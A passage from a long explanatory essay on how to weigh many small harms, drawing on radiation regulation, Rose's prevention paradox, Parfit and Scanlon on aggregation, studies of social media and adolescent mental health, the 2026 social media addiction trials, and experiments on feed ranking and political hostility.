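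The NRC's reasons have more to do with practice than with biology. ALARA was supposed to require only reasonable reductions in dose, but the NRC thinks operators and inspectors came to pursue any available reduction, "without a reasonable stopping point". It reports that the industry often spends well above the agency's own benchmark for the value of a dose reduction. The proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year by the NRC's draft estimate, which is not much for a national industry. But the NRC also argues that excessive caution has discouraged people from using nuclear power at all.

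The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the proposal would abandon ALARA even though the agency confirmed the science behind it. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that limits for workers and the public would not change.

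The NRC can consistently hold that every dose carries some risk and that some risks are too expensive to remove. But a system that relies on individual dose levels makes less use of the number of people exposed. A plant that gives 100 workers 10 mSv each and one that gives 1,000 workers 10 mSv each would reach the same level, although the linear model predicts ten times as many cancers at the second plant. A regulator needs the collective dose, or something like it, to see that difference.

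McDermott reported in July that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA and that the NRC expected to finish its own rule within months. The NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order in October, but this was a separate measure on the use of test data from government demonstration reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

### Many people at small risk

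Medicine has a similar result that doesn't depend on extrapolating to tiny doses. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. One example is Down's syndrome, which becomes more common with the mother's age. Mothers under 30 each had a very low risk, but there were so many of them that they had half of the affected babies, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13 per cent.

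Doctors naturally look for the patients at highest risk and treat them, which is efficient for those patients but does not prevent most future cases. Rose's alternative was to lower everyone's risk slightly. He calculated from a long-running American heart study that lowering the whole population's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30 per cent. He also saw that it is hard to win support for such measures, because a measure that does a lot for the population offers little to each person who takes part. He called this the prevention paradox. A company that removed autoplay from its video feed might meet the same indifference, because hardly any user would notice feeling better.

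A small shift in the average can also push many people into a range where harm is more serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that adults' sleep is normally distributed, with a mean of seven hours and a standard deviation of one hour. About 2.3 per cent then sleep less than five hours. If a feed cuts everyone's sleep by ten minutes, the share rises to 3.3 per cent, which is more than ten million extra people among a billion users. Each of them has lost only ten minutes, so the increase is worrying only if losing ten minutes does more harm to people who already sleep badly.

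Rose wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only susceptibility would distinguish the sick from the healthy. To detect the effect of smoking, they would have to compare populations with different smoking habits or look at changes over time. Similarly, in a country where nearly every teenager uses similar feeds, comparing individual teenagers may reveal mostly which of them are vulnerable and little about what the feeds do to all of them.

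### The method applied to a feed

Exposure to a feed has no unit like the sievert, but an analyst could add up the harm directly. Health economists use a unit called a healthy year, which is one year of life in full health or a longer period in poorer health that counts as equal to it. All the figures in the calculations below are invented.

Suppose a feed has 100 million users and costs each of them 0.001 healthy years annually. That is just under nine hours each, and no sensible doctor would treat it. The total is

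100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 healthy years lost per year.

If 2,500 users died 40 years early, the loss would be the same size. A regulator who heard about 2,500 deaths would open an investigation, but nobody is likely to report losing nine hours.

The harm could also take the form of a rare disaster. Suppose each session carries a one-in-ten-million chance of contributing to a user's death, and people open the feed a billion times a day. Then

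1,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 100 expected deaths per day.

This second calculation is closer to radiation, where each person faces a small chance of grave harm. In the first, everyone is certain to lose something small. Expected value is calculated the same way for both, but a grading system or a moral philosopher could treat them differently.

Both calculations also omit the relationship between dose and harm, which the linear model specifies for radiation. Treating minutes of viewing as the dose and adding them up across users works only if each extra minute does the same harm. Suppose harm grows with the square of daily viewing time. One person who watches for four hours then suffers 16 units of harm, while four people who watch for an hour each suffer 4 units in total, although the total viewing time is the same. An analyst would need to know how viewing is distributed, and a company might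 reduce harm less by trimming a few minutes from everyone's viewing than by helping its heaviest users. Rose's strategy suits risks that are spread widely, so it may not be the right one for every feed.

### How the unit of assessment changes the rating

The one-in-ten-million chance shows how much depends on the unit of assessment. If each session carries an independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one death in *n* sessions is

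1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The military standard suggests numerical ranges for its probability levels. Improbable means below one in a million, and Remote means between one in a million and one in a thousand. If each user has one session per day, the same feed gets three different ratings.

| Unit of assessment | Chance of a death | Probability level | Rating for a Catastrophic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 1 in 10 million | Improbable | Medium |
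| One user for a year | About 1 in 27,000 | Remote | Serious |
| A billion sessions, or one day's use | Almost certain, with 100 expected | Frequent | High |

Nothing about the feed differs between the rows. An analyst who works for the company could choose the top row without stating anything false.

For the nine lost hours, changing the unit instead changes the severity class. The loss can rate no higher than Medium when counted user by user. But if the analyst treats the year's loss across all users as one mishap and values a healthy year at a very modest $1,000, the loss comes to $100 million, ten times the standard's threshold for a Catastrophic mishap.

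Lawyers face the same ambiguity in the EU AI Act, which defines risk by probability and severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare it to a forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain, which could mean rain at some time in the day, at any given minute, or over part of the region. Their example for online platforms is a post that affects a user's mental health very slightly. The harm looks improbable over one interaction but much more likely over a year of them. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation that suits it, and suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. That seems an easy remedy for the table above, since a company with the per-session figure and its own traffic data could fill in all three rows in an afternoon.

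### When the total changes sign

Scaling an estimate up to a large population also scales up its error. Suppose researchers estimate the loss of 0.001 healthy years per user by comparing 10,000 users with 10,000 similar people who don't use the feed, and that the healthy years people have in a year vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. For 100 million users, the best estimate is a loss of 100,000 healthy years, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 650,000 to a gain of about 450,000. The headline number would seem precise and frightening, even though the study would not have shown whether the feed was good or bad for people.

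A much larger study would narrow the interval but leave any bias in place. For example, the people who avoid the feed may have been slightly healthier to begin with. If that difference accounts for 0.0015 healthy years, the feed's real effect is a gain of 0.0005, and the total becomes a gain of 50,000 healthy years. The bias is 13 hours a year, or about two minutes a day. Few measures of wellbeing are close to that accurate, which is one reason researchers still dispute the average effect of social media on teenagers.

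Radiation protection has also had a dispute over whether small doses harm or help. In 2015, three petitions asked the NRC to abandon the linear model, largely on the theory, known as hormesis, that low doses are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for the theory and no authoritative scientific body that recommended basing regulation on it. Specialists at least understand how radiation damages DNA, so they have a reason to expect harm even where they can't measure it. They have no comparable reason to expect harm from a feed, because it is plausible, before anyone collects data, that it keeps one teenager awake and helps another find friends.

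An average also hides how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose half of the 100 million users lose 0.012 healthy years each and the other half gain 0.010. The losses total 600,000 healthy years and the gains 500,000, so the net loss is still 100,000. If the gain were 0.012 instead, the net loss would be zero, but 50 million people would still be worse off. Whether one user's gain makes up for another's loss is a moral question that better measurement can't answer.

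### Parfit's harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that ordinary morality goes wrong about very small effects. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a thousand torturers who each used to torture one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that slightly increases the current for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as badly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. If an act can be wrong only when it has noticeable effects, none of the torturers does anything wrong. Parfit thought this absurd, and held that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause serious harm.

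He supported this with a case about thirst. A thousand wounded men lie in a desert, and many soldiers can each add a pint of water to a cart that the men will share equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he wouldn't notice. If an amount too small to notice could never ease a man's thirst, then no pint would help, and the men would be no better off with a full pint each than with a tenth of a pint. They clearly would be better off, so Parfit concluded that pain can lessen by an amount too small to feel.

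Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore tiny effects on large numbers, but thought his explanation would fail in practice because it makes each person's responsibility depend on what others do. An agency can then reply that the other acts never happened or that nobody can prove they did. She gave the example of about 400,000 American servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors claimed compensation, but courts had awarded it to only ten, because claimants struggled to prove that all the necessary exposures had occurred.

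She proposed to start from risk instead. An act that raises somebody's chance of cancer affects that person now, whatever anyone else does and whether or not the person ever notices. On this view, an analyst doesn't need to identify a set of acts or find the victims. She also described a Michigan case over the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES), in which no one could trace a given victim's injury to a given manufacturer. The court divided liability among the manufacturers by market share. One could imagine dividing responsibility for lost sleep among several video apps in the same way.

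Parfit's torturers are many people who each do a little, whereas one company decides a feed's ranking rule. If the relevant act is choosing the weights rather than showing one post, the company performs all of the acts, and Parfit's difficulty about sharing responsibility mostly disappears. It returns when many users cause the harm together. Sanchez (2014), in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*, applies Parfit's case to harassment, where each remark may be minor but the person who receives them all suffers more than a minor harm.

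Parfit treated ignoring small chances as a separate mistake, and *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell, 2021) does too. In one of Parfit's examples, a nuclear engineer disregards any failure with a one-in-a-million daily chance. If there are many reactors, each with many components that could fail in this way, the chance will soon have come up a million times, and we should expect a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to the billion sessions, and it doesn't depend on any controversial claim about imperceptible pain.

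### Scanlon's resistance to adding up

Even if small harms are real, it doesn't follow that enough of them equal a grave one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) calls a central part of this theory the "Individualist Restriction". Under this restriction, a person may object to a principle only because of what it would mean for one individual, so many people can't combine their small complaints into a large one.

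In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker at a television station is trapped under equipment and receives painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must free him however many viewers there are, because no viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as his pain. Many people agree, but simply adding up the harms would favour the viewers once there were enough of them.

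Scanlon would therefore distinguish the 2,500 early deaths from the 100 million losses of nine hours, although both add up to 100,000 healthy years, because each person who dies early has an enormous complaint while each person who loses nine hours has a tiny one. Risk complicates this. Before anything happens, every user faces the same minute chance of death and has only a small complaint, but afterwards 100 people a day have a grave one. Contractualists, the philosophers in this tradition, disagree about which moment counts. *One by one*, Steuwer's doctoral thesis, is sceptical of aggregation and argues for discounting complaints only by objective risk. On such a view, it could matter whether the danger is spread over all users or falls on a few who are already vulnerable but whom the company can't identify.

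Parfit's main reply was to imagine the choice repeated. Suppose it is always better to give one person an extra year of life than to give a million people an extra minute each. If we follow this rule a million times, with a different person receiving the year each time, everyone gains one year but forgoes about a million minutes, or 1.9 years. The rule seemed to protect individuals, but it leaves all of them worse off. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), a blog post that sets out the argument, concludes that refusing to aggregate is "indefensible".

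A commenter on the post suggested that the moral status of one such choice depends on how many others people make. Refusing to add up might then be right for a single rescue but wrong for a policy. This helps Scanlon with the television station, which faces its choice once, but would help a social media company much less, since it makes the same kind of trade every day through its ranking rule. The repetition argument also has a gap, because it assumes that everyone eventually has a turn at the large benefit. If the grave harms always fall on the same small group, repeating the choice does not make everybody worse off, and the members of that group still have the strongest complaint.

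Some philosophers take a middle position and allow harms to be added up only when each is serious enough to count against the harm on the other side. On this view, many broken legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches would. This works like a severity threshold that depends on what the harm is compared with, so a headache may count for nothing against a life but for a good deal against a mild inconvenience.

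Most changes to a feed would cause roughly a mild inconvenience. If a company turned off autoplay at midnight, users would lose some entertainment and the company would lose some revenue, but no one would die. Scanlon's restriction doesn't rule out counting lost sleep here, because each user can weigh nine hours of health against a few videos without adding anything up across people. The restriction is decisive in the opposite case, where a feed gives a little pleasure to hundreds of millions of people and contributes to the deaths of a few. A company that added everything up might conclude that the pleasure outweighed the deaths, but Scanlon would not let it add up the pleasure in this way.

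## Social media and adolescent mental health

The severity of social media's harms is hard to rate because nearly everyone uses it, but studies usually find that its average effect on people is small. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) reports that 4.3 billion people had an account in 2021 and that the average user spent about two and a half hours a day on these services. Young Americans' mental health got worse as the services spread. Between 2008 and 2018, the number of 18- to 23-year-olds who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 per cent. But many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show whether social media was responsible.

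### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages before the general public could join in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues collected the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges and matched them with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. Their main analysis uses 359,827 responses.

Braghieri and colleagues used difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that depression rises from 24 to 27 per cent at a college that has just received Facebook, and from 25 to 26 per cent at a college that does not yet have it. The estimated effect of Facebook is the difference between the two rises, 2 percentage points. This comparison removes any fixed difference between the colleges and anything that affects all students alike, such as a recession. It assumes that, without Facebook, depression would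 have changed by the same amount at both colleges. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that mental health was already changing differently across the colleges they studied in the semesters before Facebook arrived.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). That would leave the median student with worse mental health than about 53 per cent of students. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that the effect is about 22 per cent as large as that of losing a job. On a standard depression questionnaire, it corresponds to an increase from 25 to 27 per cent in the share of students classed as depressed, or one more student in every 50.

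Students whose age, sex and similar traits already put them at higher risk of mental illness did worst. They also became more likely to be diagnosed with depression, go to therapy and take antidepressants. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, had less money or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, which suggests that many were comparing their social lives with their classmates'.

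This is probably the best evidence that a social network can harm a whole community's mental health, but it is poor evidence about recommenders because no software was ranking posts. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the site had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. A modern feed might make the comparisons more painful, or it might reduce them by showing more videos from strangers and fewer posts from classmates.

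### Paying people to leave

Experiments can test the current products more directly. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had recently felt happy, depressed and anxious. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which owns both platforms, but the outside academics made the final decisions about the analysis and the text.

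| What changed | People | Average effect, in standard deviations | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook reached their college | US students, 2004–06 | 0.085 worse | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| They left Facebook | US adults, 2020 | 0.060 better | *p* < 0.001 |
| They left Instagram | US adults, 2020 | 0.041 better | About 0.01 to 0.07 |
| They left Instagram | US women aged 18–24, 2020 | 0.111 better | About 0.04 to 0.18 |

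The Instagram average is less certain than its interval suggests. The researchers examined 61 outcomes, most of them political, and when they adjusted for the number of tests, the result no longer met the standard they had set in advance. The larger figure for young women comes from an unplanned analysis. For Facebook, the benefit was larger among people over 35, contrary to what the public debate about teenagers would suggest.

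Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the improvement was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, roughly five times as much as leaving a platform did.

However, tracking data from some participants showed that people who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, while those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The Instagram experiment therefore compares using Instagram with using other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. If those apps have similar effects, the experiment could miss most of the harm that all of these apps, including Instagram, do together.

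Fewer than one per cent of the people invited completed the study, and all of them were adults. The college study doesn't cover younger teenagers either, so applying these estimates to a 13-year-old means extrapolating.

### Why the correlations are tiny

Most research on teenagers and social media simply measures how much they use it and how they feel. Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, summarise several reviews of such work as finding a correlation of about −0.12, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Squaring the correlation shows that use is associated with about 1.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing. If both measures are normally distributed, about 54 per cent of the heavier-using half of teenagers would be in the half with lower wellbeing.

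Part of the reason is poor measurement. People are bad at estimating their own screen time, and random errors weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of use × reliability of wellbeing)

If the true correlation were −0.20 and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, researchers would observe a correlation of about −0.13. Hours are also a crude measure of exposure, since an hour of messaging friends counts the same as an hour of watching videos about dieting.

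Confounding can bias the figure in either direction. Some teenagers may go online because they are lonely, which makes social media look worse than it is. Others may go online because they have friends to talk to, which makes it look better. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own participants, the estimates differed from the experimental ones in directions they couldn't have predicted.

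Near-universal use also makes harm harder to detect by comparing users with non-users, as in Rose's example of a country where everyone smokes. After Babel, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter, gives the hypothetical example of a 12-year-old girl who starts spending five hours a day on Instagram in 2011, when none of her friends has an account. If Instagram makes her anxious, a researcher will see a clear difference between her and her friends, and quitting will help her. By 2015, most of her classmates have joined, and a girl who stays off may be lonely because her friends now socialize online. Users and non-users may then both be worse off than before, with little difference between them.

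The argument is plausible, and it identifies a harm that no experiment on scattered individuals could measure. But it could become impossible to refute if its supporters treat every small correlation as a sign of a large group effect. The college study offers a partial test because Facebook reached whole campuses at once. The effect of Facebook's arrival on severe depression was 0.07 standard deviations. The comparable figure was 0.09 in an earlier experiment, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues' *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), which paid individuals to leave Facebook. If group effects were much larger than individual ones, the campus figure should have been well above 0.09. Braghieri and colleagues draw this inference cautiously because the two studies differed in dates, participants and methods.

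A national age limit could provide a better test. Since December 2025, Australian law has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The law applies to a whole age group, so it should reduce the pressure to be online because everyone else is. But it took effect across the country on one day, so researchers can't compare regions affected earlier and later, as they did with colleges. They have to compare under-16s with slightly older Australians or teenagers abroad, and allow for children who get around the law.

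### When a small effect matters

Psychologists disagree about how to treat effects of this size. David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued in 2019 that even a correlation of 0.05 could matter in the fairly short run if it operated repeatedly. They used an example from baseball. A batter's skill explains only about a third of one per cent of whether he gets a hit on a given turn, a correlation of about 0.056, yet nobody thinks skill is unimportant in baseball. If luck is independent each time, the correlation between skill and average results over *n* turns is

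*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²) / *n*)

With *r* = 0.056 and a season of 550 turns, this comes to about 0.8.

Friedrich Götz and colleagues went further in 2022 and called small effects the indispensable foundation of psychology, because most behaviour has many causes that can each contribute only a little. Farid Anvari and colleagues replied in 2023 that the field now risked accepting every small effect as potentially important. An effect may grow with repetition, but people may also get used to the cause or counteract it. Anyone who claims that an effect accumulates should therefore give reasons that others can check.

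Anvari and colleagues have the stronger argument about social media. The baseball calculation starts from a single turn at bat, but the correlation of −0.12 describes teenagers who may have used these apps for years. It already includes any harm that has built up over that time, so multiplying it by another thousand evenings would count the same harm twice. Adding up harm across people doesn't have this problem, because the survey figure describes a typical person and doesn't include the size of the population.

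The college study supplies some of the evidence that Anvari and colleagues ask for. The estimated harm grew with time since Facebook's arrival, for up to two and a half years. This is consistent with harm accumulating and is evidence against students getting used to the site, at least in that period.

Hilbert and colleagues compare the correlation of −0.12 with the −0.11 between childhood lead exposure and adult IQ, which helped to justify decades of regulation. The comparison shows that a correlation of this size need not be trivial. However, lead differs from social media in that scientists know how it damages the brain and nobody benefits from exposure to it.

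### Who is behind the average

Some teenagers benefit from Instagram, or believe they do. In the internal company research that the whistleblower Frances Haugen released, one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves, and that figure made headlines. According to Hilbert and colleagues, the same chart showed 37 per cent saying it made them feel better. Both figures are based on teenagers' own views of how Instagram affected them, so they are weak evidence of its actual effects.

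An average benefit of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving a platform could arise in very different ways:

| Possible pattern | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Everyone gains slightly by leaving | 100% × 0.06 = 0.06 |
| A tenth gain a lot and nobody else changes | 10% × 0.60 = 0.06 |
| Some gain a lot and others lose | 15% × 0.80 − 10% × 0.60 = 0.06 |

Under the third pattern, the platform would seriously harm 15 per cent of its users and help another 10 per cent. Researchers can't tell these patterns apart using only the experiment's average result, because each participant either leaves the platform or stays, and nobody can observe how that person would have felt in the other group.

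Researchers can look for groups that respond differently, or follow the same people over time. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite a study of adolescents in which more social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others, and little or no change for the rest. They warn that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, but also that poorly designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings. The two deactivation experiments illustrate this unreliability. In the earlier one, people who began in a worse emotional state benefited more from leaving Facebook, but the far larger 2025 experiment found no significant difference of that kind.

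### Counting "bad" recommendations

Researchers can also look for harm in what the software recommends. In an algorithm audit, they give a recommender a starting point, such as a search or a video, and record what it offers next. Hilbert and colleagues combined 151 audits from 33 studies and sorted the recommendations into "good", neutral, and "bad", meaning potentially harmful. They chose these crude labels to avoid false precision.

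The estimated share of bad recommendations across the audits was roughly 8 to 10 per cent. The plain average was 10.1 per cent, or 8.9 per cent without three extreme audits, and half of the audits found less than 5.9 per cent. A smaller set of audits also counted good recommendations, such as accurate vaccine information, which averaged 24 per cent.

The review covers teenagers' mental health less than the headline figure suggests. Only 12 of the audits dealt with mental health and 20 with harm to children, compared with 67 on misinformation. YouTube accounted for 86 audits and Instagram for one. Some auditors also searched specifically for risky material, such as claims that vaccines cause autism, so their results don't represent ordinary viewing.

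Even a perfect count of bad recommendations would measure only exposure. If a teenager scrolls past 200 recommended videos a day and 8 per cent of them are bad, she is exposed to 16 bad videos a day, or nearly 6,000 a year. Most of these do nothing to most viewers. To estimate harm, an analyst would need to know how likely a teenager is to watch such a video and how likely watching it is to hurt her, neither of which the audits measure.

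Hilbert and colleagues compare the rate with food inspections, and their figures show that exposure and harm are only loosely related. Inspectors find salmonella in about 7.5 per cent of the food samples they test and listeria in 7 to 12 per cent. Yet salmonella sickens about 0.4 per cent of Americans a year, about 400 times the share sickened by listeria (0.001 per cent). Listeria kills a much larger share of the people it sickens, so the annual deaths are closer, at about 420 from salmonella and 260 from listeria.

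The average also doesn't show how exposure differs between users. After Hilbert and colleagues removed four audits of children's channels that came from a single study, recommenders offered bad material about 10 per cent of the time after a bad starting point and 3 per cent after a good one. A user who is already looking at self-harm videos might therefore see several times as much bad material, on average, as someone who isn't. However, this result depends on excluding the four audits, which found that children's channels often led to videos not meant for children.

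A content audit would also miss the harm in the earlier sleep example, because every video might be harmless on its own while autoplay keeps a child awake until two in the morning.

### The 2026 trials

American juries have considered almost exactly what the audits leave out. In a Los Angeles trial that began in February 2026, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. argued that Meta and Google's YouTube designed their products to hook children. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and testified that she was on social media "all day long" as a child. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors to disregard the content of posts and videos, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what other people post.

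Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media. Its data showed she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for an average of about a minute a day.

K.G.M.'s lawyers had to show that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, which in California means more than a remote or trivial contribution. They didn't have to prove that the platforms were the only cause of her illness, or even the main one. As in most civil cases, the jury only had to find that her claims were more likely true than not.

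On 25 March the jury found for her against both companies, with two of the twelve jurors consistently dissenting. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) had separate questions about design and warnings. The jury answered yes to every question, including whether YouTube knew or should have known that its design or operation was likely to be dangerous to a minor who used it in a foreseeable way. Unlike the car safety standard, the form did not require a malfunction, so the jury could find the company negligent even if a feature worked as intended.

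The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Throughout the trial, their lawyers had questioned whether the evidence extended to content that Section 230 protects. Content and design are hard to separate, since an endless feed is unlikely to hook many children unless its content interests them.

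K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. Later bellwethers have produced little information. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that one plaintiff settled with three companies in July and dropped her case against Meta. Two teenagers whose joint trial was about to open in November settled with all four defendants. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies had decent defences on causation, because it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a specific person, but that they feared how juries would react.

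State governments have obtained much larger sums. In August, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, ending a federal trial and settling claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The size of a settlement reflects the risk of losing in court as well as any harm done, and settling is not an admission of liability.

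Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival left one more student in 50 depressed, but they can't identify which students those were. The Los Angeles jury decided that two companies' negligence had harmed one particular woman, without determining how many others were harmed as she was. A safety analyst needs population estimates like Braghieri's for the probability column and could use the verdict as an example of how severe the outcome can be.

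### What grade the evidence supports

An analyst using the military scale would have to grade the average change in mood as Negligible, because a few per cent of people feeling happy slightly less often doesn't cause anyone to lose a day's work. Because exposure is constant, the overall risk rating would be Medium.

Grading depression gives a different result. The standard defines an episode that makes someone miss at least one day of work as Marginal. The college study's estimate of 2 extra cases per 100 students is Probable, the level for chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and a Marginal harm at that level is rated Serious in the matrix. At the low end of the study's confidence interval, the increase would be nearer 1 in 200, which is Occasional and lowers the rating to Medium. Assessing a whole population instead of one student raises the probability to Frequent but leaves the rating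 at Serious, so the unit of assessment makes little difference in this case.

A suicide would be rated Catastrophic, and some families blame social media for their children's deaths. But the experiments and court cases provide no rate for such deaths, so an analyst can't choose a probability row in the matrix. Leaving the probability blank would be more honest than entering Improbable, which means the chance is below one in a million.

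If an analyst treated the states' claims as one mishap and Meta's settlement as its cost, that cost would be about 1,700 times the money column's $10 million threshold for Catastrophic, even though each teenager's low mood would still count as Negligible.

Marginal severity with a Serious rating seems the most defensible grade for students and young adults, although it relies heavily on a study of a website that had no feed. For younger teenagers, it is a reasonable working assumption until someone measures the effect on them directly. Under the military procedure, a program manager can't accept a Serious risk alone. The equivalent in a social media company would be to have someone more senior than the team that sets the ranking weights decide whether to accept the risk.

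## Feed ranking, political hostility and violence

A feed can harm its own users, for example by making a teenager depressed, but it can also do political harm by changing how users treat other people, some of whom may never use it. It is hard to hold any one party responsible for this political harm, because the victim may be a whole community and the feed may be only one of several causes.

Researchers in the United States often study affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the other party rather than disagreement with their policies. They usually measure it by asking people to rate their feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A two-degree drop over a week injures nobody, so it would rate as Negligible at most on the military severity scale. People worry about affective polarization because citizens who despise each other may be more willing to accept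 unfair elections or violence.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied the Twitter (now X) feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order.

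The ranked tweets expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more anger, by 0.47. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75. The ranked tweets also made users feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

Users did not seem to want this. They valued the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but valued the ranked political tweets less. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted to read about politics.

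When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what each user asked for, anger and hostility fell. Hostility fell almost entirely because the new order removed attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new order also left out many tweets by the other side. Giving people the political posts they ask for could therefore leave them with a more one-sided feed.

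The audit measured feelings about each tweet straight after reading it, so it can't show whether anyone was more hostile a week later.

### Experiments on people's feeds

Several teams have tested whether such reactions last by changing people's feeds and surveying them afterwards. The best-known experiment was run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one and followed them for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. The chronological feed did not significantly change their affective polarization, issue polarization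 or political knowledge.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on X without the company's help, and tested switching both to and from the ranked feed. They randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 had used the ranked one.

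Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Switching it on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party allegiance.

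Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why switching the ranked feed on had an effect but switching it off did not. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and more political activists, and people who were new to it began to follow conservative activists. People who later go back to a chronological feed still see posts from those accounts, so switching the ranking off doesn't undo its effect. Another possibility is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed react differently to a switch than people who had kept the default. The team could rule out this explanation only for traits they had measured, such as age and education.

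In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept X's ranking and changed only users' exposure to hostile posts. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven. It pushed flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment, with 727 people, and inserted extra ones in the other, with 529.

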